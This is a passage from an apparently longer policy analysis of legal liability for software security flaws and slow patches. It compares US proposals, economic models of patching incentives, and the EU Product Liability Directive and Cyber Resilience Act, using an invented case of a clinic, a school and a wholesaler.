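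Under this test the maker's mistake is shipping the flawed program, so the speed of the patch does not affect whether the maker is liable. Makers would still have a reason to hurry, because each extra week adds victims who can sue. But a customer has no claim if the original design was reasonable and only the repair was slow. American courts generally do not require manufacturers to recall or improve products they have already sold, so a legislature would have to add a duty to patch.

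Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposes combining three rules. The first is a floor, a list of well-known mistakes, such as default passwords, that would make a company almost automatically liable if an attacker exploited one and caused harm. Dempsey would draw the list from the 934 common weaknesses that MITRE, a government-funded research organisation, had catalogued by early 2024. Under the second rule, courts would apply the defective-product test to other flaws. The third is a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it met a defined standard for sound development practices.

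Dempsey's examples of sound practices were listing a program's components, testing it with random input, and analysing its code automatically. These all happen mainly before release. Unless the standard also covered repairs, a company could qualify for the safe harbour and then take 106 days to release a patch.

*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposed a similar pair of rules, with immunity for listed best practices and automatic liability for listed worst ones. The immunity would cover only the part of the software that complied. Examples of best practices include a channel for reporting flaws and a record of how the maker responds to each report. A regulator could easily add a deadline for responding, but makers would then have little legal reason to finish earlier, a problem Bambauer and Teplinsky recognise. They would also give makers three years, with extensions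 of up to two years, to bring old code up to standard before automatic liability applied to it.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress, drafted a law that would have made a company liable if it did not release a patch within 90 days of learning about a flaw. Customers could recover for physical harm, damaged property and economic losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the company's annual revenue. Musser notes that anyone whose loss came within the 90 days would get nothing, however careless the company had been in writing the code. Attackers may also find the flaw within the 90 days, which is more likely when AI tools can search for it.

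Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) takes a different approach, borrowed from car safety law. Car makers cannot prevent every crash, but they must design cars that protect people when one happens. Choi applies this idea to software that controls physical machines, where a failure can look much like an ordinary accident, as a review in Jotwell put it. In the invented case, a court taking this approach would focus less on the date of the patch than on whether the program limited the damage, for instance by keeping an intruder in one part of the system from reaching the rest.

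| Test | Clinic, 20 May | School, 10 June | Wholesaler, 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Can recover if an 80-day delay was unreasonable | Stronger claim, because attacks had been under way for weeks | Weaker claim, because a patch had been available for 47 days |
| Defective product | Can recover if a safer design was feasible | Same | Same, but probably reduced for its own delay |
| Dempsey's floor | Can recover if the flaw is on the list | Same | Same, but the maker would blame the delay |
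| 90-day rule | Nothing | Can recover | Probably nothing |
| Crashworthiness | Can recover if the program failed to contain the intruder | Same | Same, but probably reduced for its own delay |

### Rushed patches and ordinary bugs

Most of these proposals apply only when an attacker exploits a flaw. Musser argues that this gives makers the wrong incentive, because they would pay for a breach but not for an outage caused by a hasty patch.

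Suppose the maker has a half-tested patch on day 88. Releasing it now would create a 10% chance of a $5 million outage for customers, or an average loss of $500,000. Two more weeks of testing would remove that risk but leave customers with a 1% chance of a $20 million breach, or an average loss of $200,000. Customers would be better off waiting. But under the 90-day rule, the maker would be liable for most of the breaches in those two weeks and for none of the outages, so it would release the patch now.

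Under the same rule, CrowdStrike would not have been liable for its 2024 outage. The Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian hackers used to spread the 2017 NotPetya attack could have been liable, although it could probably have done little to stop them.

Musser would instead treat software developers like doctors or lawyers, who can be liable to their clients when careless work causes only financial loss. Developers would be liable for all kinds of harmful errors, but only to customers who had a contract with them or something close to one. This would remove the incentive to rush and keep the number of claimants manageable, but it would exclude many of the people who most need a claim that does not depend on a contract. Pupils whose records leaked from the school could not sue the maker, and neither could most of the MOVEit victims.

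### Objections to liability

Steven Lipner of SAFECode, who created Microsoft's process for secure development, argues in *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024) that Dempsey's floor wrongly assumes that programmers can reliably avoid certain mistakes. Memory-handling errors have been widely known for 30 years but still account for about 70% of reported flaws in major products, and tools that search for them raise many false alarms. Detailed lists of forbidden errors also go out of date. Microsoft's 2011 guide listed 32 memory errors that its programmers had to fix, but the list depended on one tool from 2008 and two programming languages.

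Lipner also predicts an "avalanche" of lawsuits. Even if courts dismissed most of them, companies would spend money on lawyers and records that they could have spent on security. Lipner would rather have companies sign a statement about their practices, publish those practices in detail and face occasional government audits. This alternative is weaker now that the US government has stopped requiring such statements from its own suppliers.

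These objections are much stronger against a law on how companies write code than against one on how quickly they repair it. A court can see that a maker received a report on 1 March and released a patch on 15 June without understanding memory errors. It would still need expert evidence on whether the repair was difficult, but that is a narrower question than whether millions of lines of code were good enough. AI also weakens the argument that memory errors are too hard to find. If a maker can cheaply run a model over its code before release, a court may eventually treat failing to do so like the missing radio on the tugboat.

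Another objection, which supporters of liability partly accept, is that judges and juries are poor regulators. Dempsey told Pell that a jury usually gives a verdict without reasons, so programmers learn little from it, and that case-by-case rulings on car safety took decades. These problems are the argument for fixed lists and safe harbours. Lipner doubts that anyone can certify compliance with them, because few people have the skill to judge a secure development process and most of them would rather build one. The government tried to create a similar certification scheme in 2004 but gave up.

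Critics also fear that liability would discourage new products. In R Street Institute's *Software liability*, the policy analyst Brandon Pugh worried that people would exploit a new regime for money and set companies up for failure. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that large companies may welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals, and suggest temporary subsidies and a limit on what small firms would owe.

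Limits on damages need careful drafting. The Solarium proposal appears to cap the damages in each lawsuit, but not the total. When hackers compromised SolarWinds in 2020, its customers included 425 of the Fortune 500. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, calculates that if each had recovered 15% of SolarWinds' annual revenue, the company would have owed almost 64 times that revenue. As with contractual caps, a single limit for all claims from one event would solve most of this problem. Musser criticizes most proposals for concentrating on when a company should be liable and giving little attention to what happens after that.

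*Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that companies often deliberately skip secure coding practices to save money and release products sooner. If so, some of the innovation that liability would slow is the release of products before they are safe.

There is far more agreement about open-source software. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles, and Musser reports that none of them supported liability for open-source developers. Volunteers who give code away earn nothing from it to pay damages with, and might stop if they were held liable. Most proposals would instead make a company liable for the open-source components in the products it sells, such as the PHP code inside a firewall.

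### What the economic models predict

Economists have studied how users behave when somebody else pays for their losses, a question the legal debate often skips. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modelled a software maker and many users who can infect one another. They compared making the maker pay for users' losses, making it pay for users' patching costs, and imposing security standards.

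Suppose a firm that leaves a flaw open loses $3,000 on average, and attackers who get in this way cost other firms another $2,000. A small office can install the patch for $1,000. A factory has to stop production to install it, so patching costs the factory $4,000. In both cases, patching costs less than the $5,000 of harm it prevents.

| Who pays | Small office | Factory | Total cost to everyone |
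|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm bears its own costs | Patches | Does not patch | $6,000 |
| Maker pays 80% of each firm's losses | Does not patch | Does not patch | $10,000 |
| Maker pays half of each firm's patching cost | Patches | Patches | $5,000 |

If the maker covers 80% of the losses, the small office expects to lose only $600 by ignoring the patch, so it no longer spends $1,000 to install it. If the maker pays half the cost of patching, the factory pays $2,000 to avoid a $3,000 loss, so it patches.

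August and Tunca's results are more complicated because the software maker in their model also sets a price and, in the long run, decides how much to invest in security. When software quality was fixed, holding the maker liable for losses did not improve overall welfare. Making it pay for patching could help if patching was expensive and attacks before a patch were unlikely, or if patching was cheap and such attacks were likely. When the maker could improve its software, liability for losses still did not help if these early attacks were rare, but it increased both investment and welfare if they were common. Making the maker pay part of the patching cost helped in the long run only if patching was cheap.

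Before a patch exists, careful and careless users are equally exposed, so compensating them for losses does not make them more careless. Requiring the software maker to pay that compensation gives it a reason to find flaws before attackers do. Suppose better testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million zero-day attack from 10% to 4%, which reduces customers' expected losses by $3 million. A maker that pays none of the losses may skip the testing, while one that pays more than two-thirds of them will do it.

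*Security Patch Management* (2008), by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Jie Zhang, models a software maker that chooses how often to release patches and a firm that chooses how often to install them. The total cost is lowest when the two schedules match, but they often differ because each side considers only its own costs. If the maker releases patches monthly and the firm installs them every three months, some patches wait for two months.

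In the model, sharing the cost of patching could bring the schedules into line, but liability for damage could not do so on its own unless they already matched. A firm that receives compensation has less reason to install patches more often. But the model takes the number of flaws as given, so it leaves out better code, the main benefit that supporters expect from liability. It also has only one maker and one firm, whereas a real maker's schedule has to suit thousands of customers.

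American law generally leaves software buyers to pay for patching, rather than sharing the cost with the maker. When a serious flaw came to light in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Musser explains that such costs are like the cost of repairing a faulty product, which buyers normally pay unless the seller has promised otherwise. A maker therefore saves nothing by releasing patches that are easier to install.

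If AI lets attackers strike before users can patch, the economists' models provide a stronger case for making companies pay for losses than they did when written. This applies to flaws that already have a patch as well as to zero-days. A customer that needs a day to test a patch cannot protect itself against an exploit that appears six hours after the patch's release, so compensating it would do little to encourage carelessness. It is not yet certain that these early attacks are becoming more common, since their share fell in VulnCheck's data for early 2026. The models also assume that the maker can reduce the number of flaws at a reasonable cost. If AI finds flaws faster than a careful company can remove them, liability works more like a tax, which customers pay through higher prices.

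A law can also avoid the problem in the example by refusing compensation to users who ignored a patch. The small office would then bear any loss from skipping the patch, so it would install it as before.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than any US proposal. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it.

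The right belongs to people, not companies. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. They cannot claim for financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. An insurer that has paid the person can take over the claim. In the invented case, the clinic, the school and the wholesaler could not claim for lost income or recovery costs. If a defect in the product caused the harm, a patient injured by the clinic's equipment could claim, and so could someone whose family photographs the attackers destroyed.

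A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the product probably had no defect when it went on sale. It loses this defence if it still controlled the product's updates and the defect comes from a lack of security updates needed to keep the product safe. The maker is not responsible if it supplied the updates and the owner did not install them, and a court can reduce compensation if the owner was careless.

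Under the directive, a criminal's part in the harm also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. American courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable when criminals misused their products. In one case, a judge ruled for the maker of Tylenol after somebody had poisoned its capsules.

The directive sets no fixed deadline for a patch, so courts will have to decide when a patch came too late. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A mandatory rule about patching could therefore make a claim much easier to prove.

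Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Some states will probably be late, as many were with NIS2. Directives bind governments, so an injured person in a late state cannot rely on this one directly against a company, and the older national law would apply until parliament acts. Under the old rules, it was often unclear whether software on its own was a product.

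### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network to fix flaws "without delay" in a way that reflects the risk. It doesn't cover most stand-alone cloud services. The Act applies directly, without national laws, and national authorities enforce it. Makers must supply security updates free of charge, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a product made specially for it. Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically unless the user switches this off.

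The maker must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for a shorter time. The maker can limit fixes to the newest version if users can move to it free of charge and without other costs. These rules would help a customer whose contract outlasts its supplier's support, although the customer may still have to pay for its own testing.

A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Under this rule, the clinic in the invented case might have heard about the attacks in time to disconnect its server a month before the patch existed.

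Before the law passed, dozens of security experts warned that government files on unpatched flaws would be a target for spies. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional cases but keeps the 24-hour reporting deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws under attack, including in products already on the market |
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after this date |
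| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's duties to supply updates and build secure products apply |

People can sue over a missing security update about a year before the act's duty to supply updates applies. During that year, claimants will have to rely more on what users could reasonably expect.

A company that breaks the act's main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not cover non-commercial open-source projects, and non-profit foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A fine does not compensate customers, but a business buyer can refer to the act in a contract and ask for a specific number of days in place of "without delay".

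### The United States

The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law on software liability. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes the strategy's aim of preventing companies "with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract". A law with that wording could still have let companies without market power disclaim liability and let those with it limit theirs. The strategy also proposed a safe harbour for companies that develop and maintain software securely. No such law had passed when the administration left office.

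The Trump administration dropped Biden's plans for stricter rules on federal contractors and, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promised to streamline regulation and reduce the cost of compliance. Musser expected that only another serious attack on the government would test this position. Congress has not passed a software-liability law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems and restrict some contract terms that limit liability, but it would not cover software flaws in general.

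Federal agencies can still act against companies with poor security. The Federal Trade Commission has penalised firms after data breaches, and its settlements have required a fairly consistent set of minimum practices. Musser notes that the agency's authority over data security is still in doubt and that such cases do not compensate victims.

Several states have created safe harbours, mostly for companies that hold data rather than for software makers. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. Choi writes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that Ohio relied mainly on standards from NIST. Some hope more widely that these standards could settle what counts as reasonable care, which Choi describes as a search for a "quick-fix solution". Dempsey explains that this is difficult because NIST's software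 framework lets each company define its own risks and choose its own measures, so a company that underestimates the danger can comply with weak security.

A company can also qualify under Ohio's law by following both the payment-card standard, which has a one-month patching deadline, and another recognised framework. A state that wanted its safe harbour to speed up repairs could add a shorter deadline for flaws in the KEV catalog.

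### Duties on makers or deadlines on users

The EU's law on products puts most of the responsibility on makers, while CISA's directive and India's guidelines put it on users. Michael Price of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that the European approach could improve products across the industry but might slow innovation. He said the American approach leaves customers to make up for insecure products. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security firm Vulners thought it sensible to hold the companies that write the code responsible, but warned that complying with the European rules would not automatically give attackers less time.

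Putting the duty on the maker is cheaper when the maker can fix a problem once for everybody. Suppose 10,000 firms each spend $200 installing a patch, for a total of $2 million. If the maker could have prevented the flaw for $500,000, it should have done so. Users cannot arrange this saving themselves, and a patching deadline only makes them spend the $2 million sooner. A duty on makers also protects people who have no contract and no technical staff.

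But the maker often cannot install a patch itself, and releasing one within a day does not shorten the weeks that customers typically take to install it. Old equipment and volunteer-run software may have no maker that a law can reach. For these, the law can only set a deadline for users, and it has to let them meet it by disconnecting the product.

Automatic updates let the maker both issue a fix and install it. They suit home routers and office laptops, whose owners would otherwise forget to patch. But one faulty update can stop thousands of businesses, so a law that encourages automatic updates should make the maker liable for outages as well as breaches.

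For other business software, a law could make the maker bear the loss until customers have had a fair chance to install the patch, and make the customer bear it after that. If customers had three days to patch a flaw under attack, the maker would pay for the breaches at the clinic and the school, provided it had been too slow to release the patch, and the wholesaler would bear its own loss. Each party would then pay for the delay it could have prevented. Applying the rule would require knowing when the attacker got in, so victims who claim compensation would also have to disclose what their investigators found.
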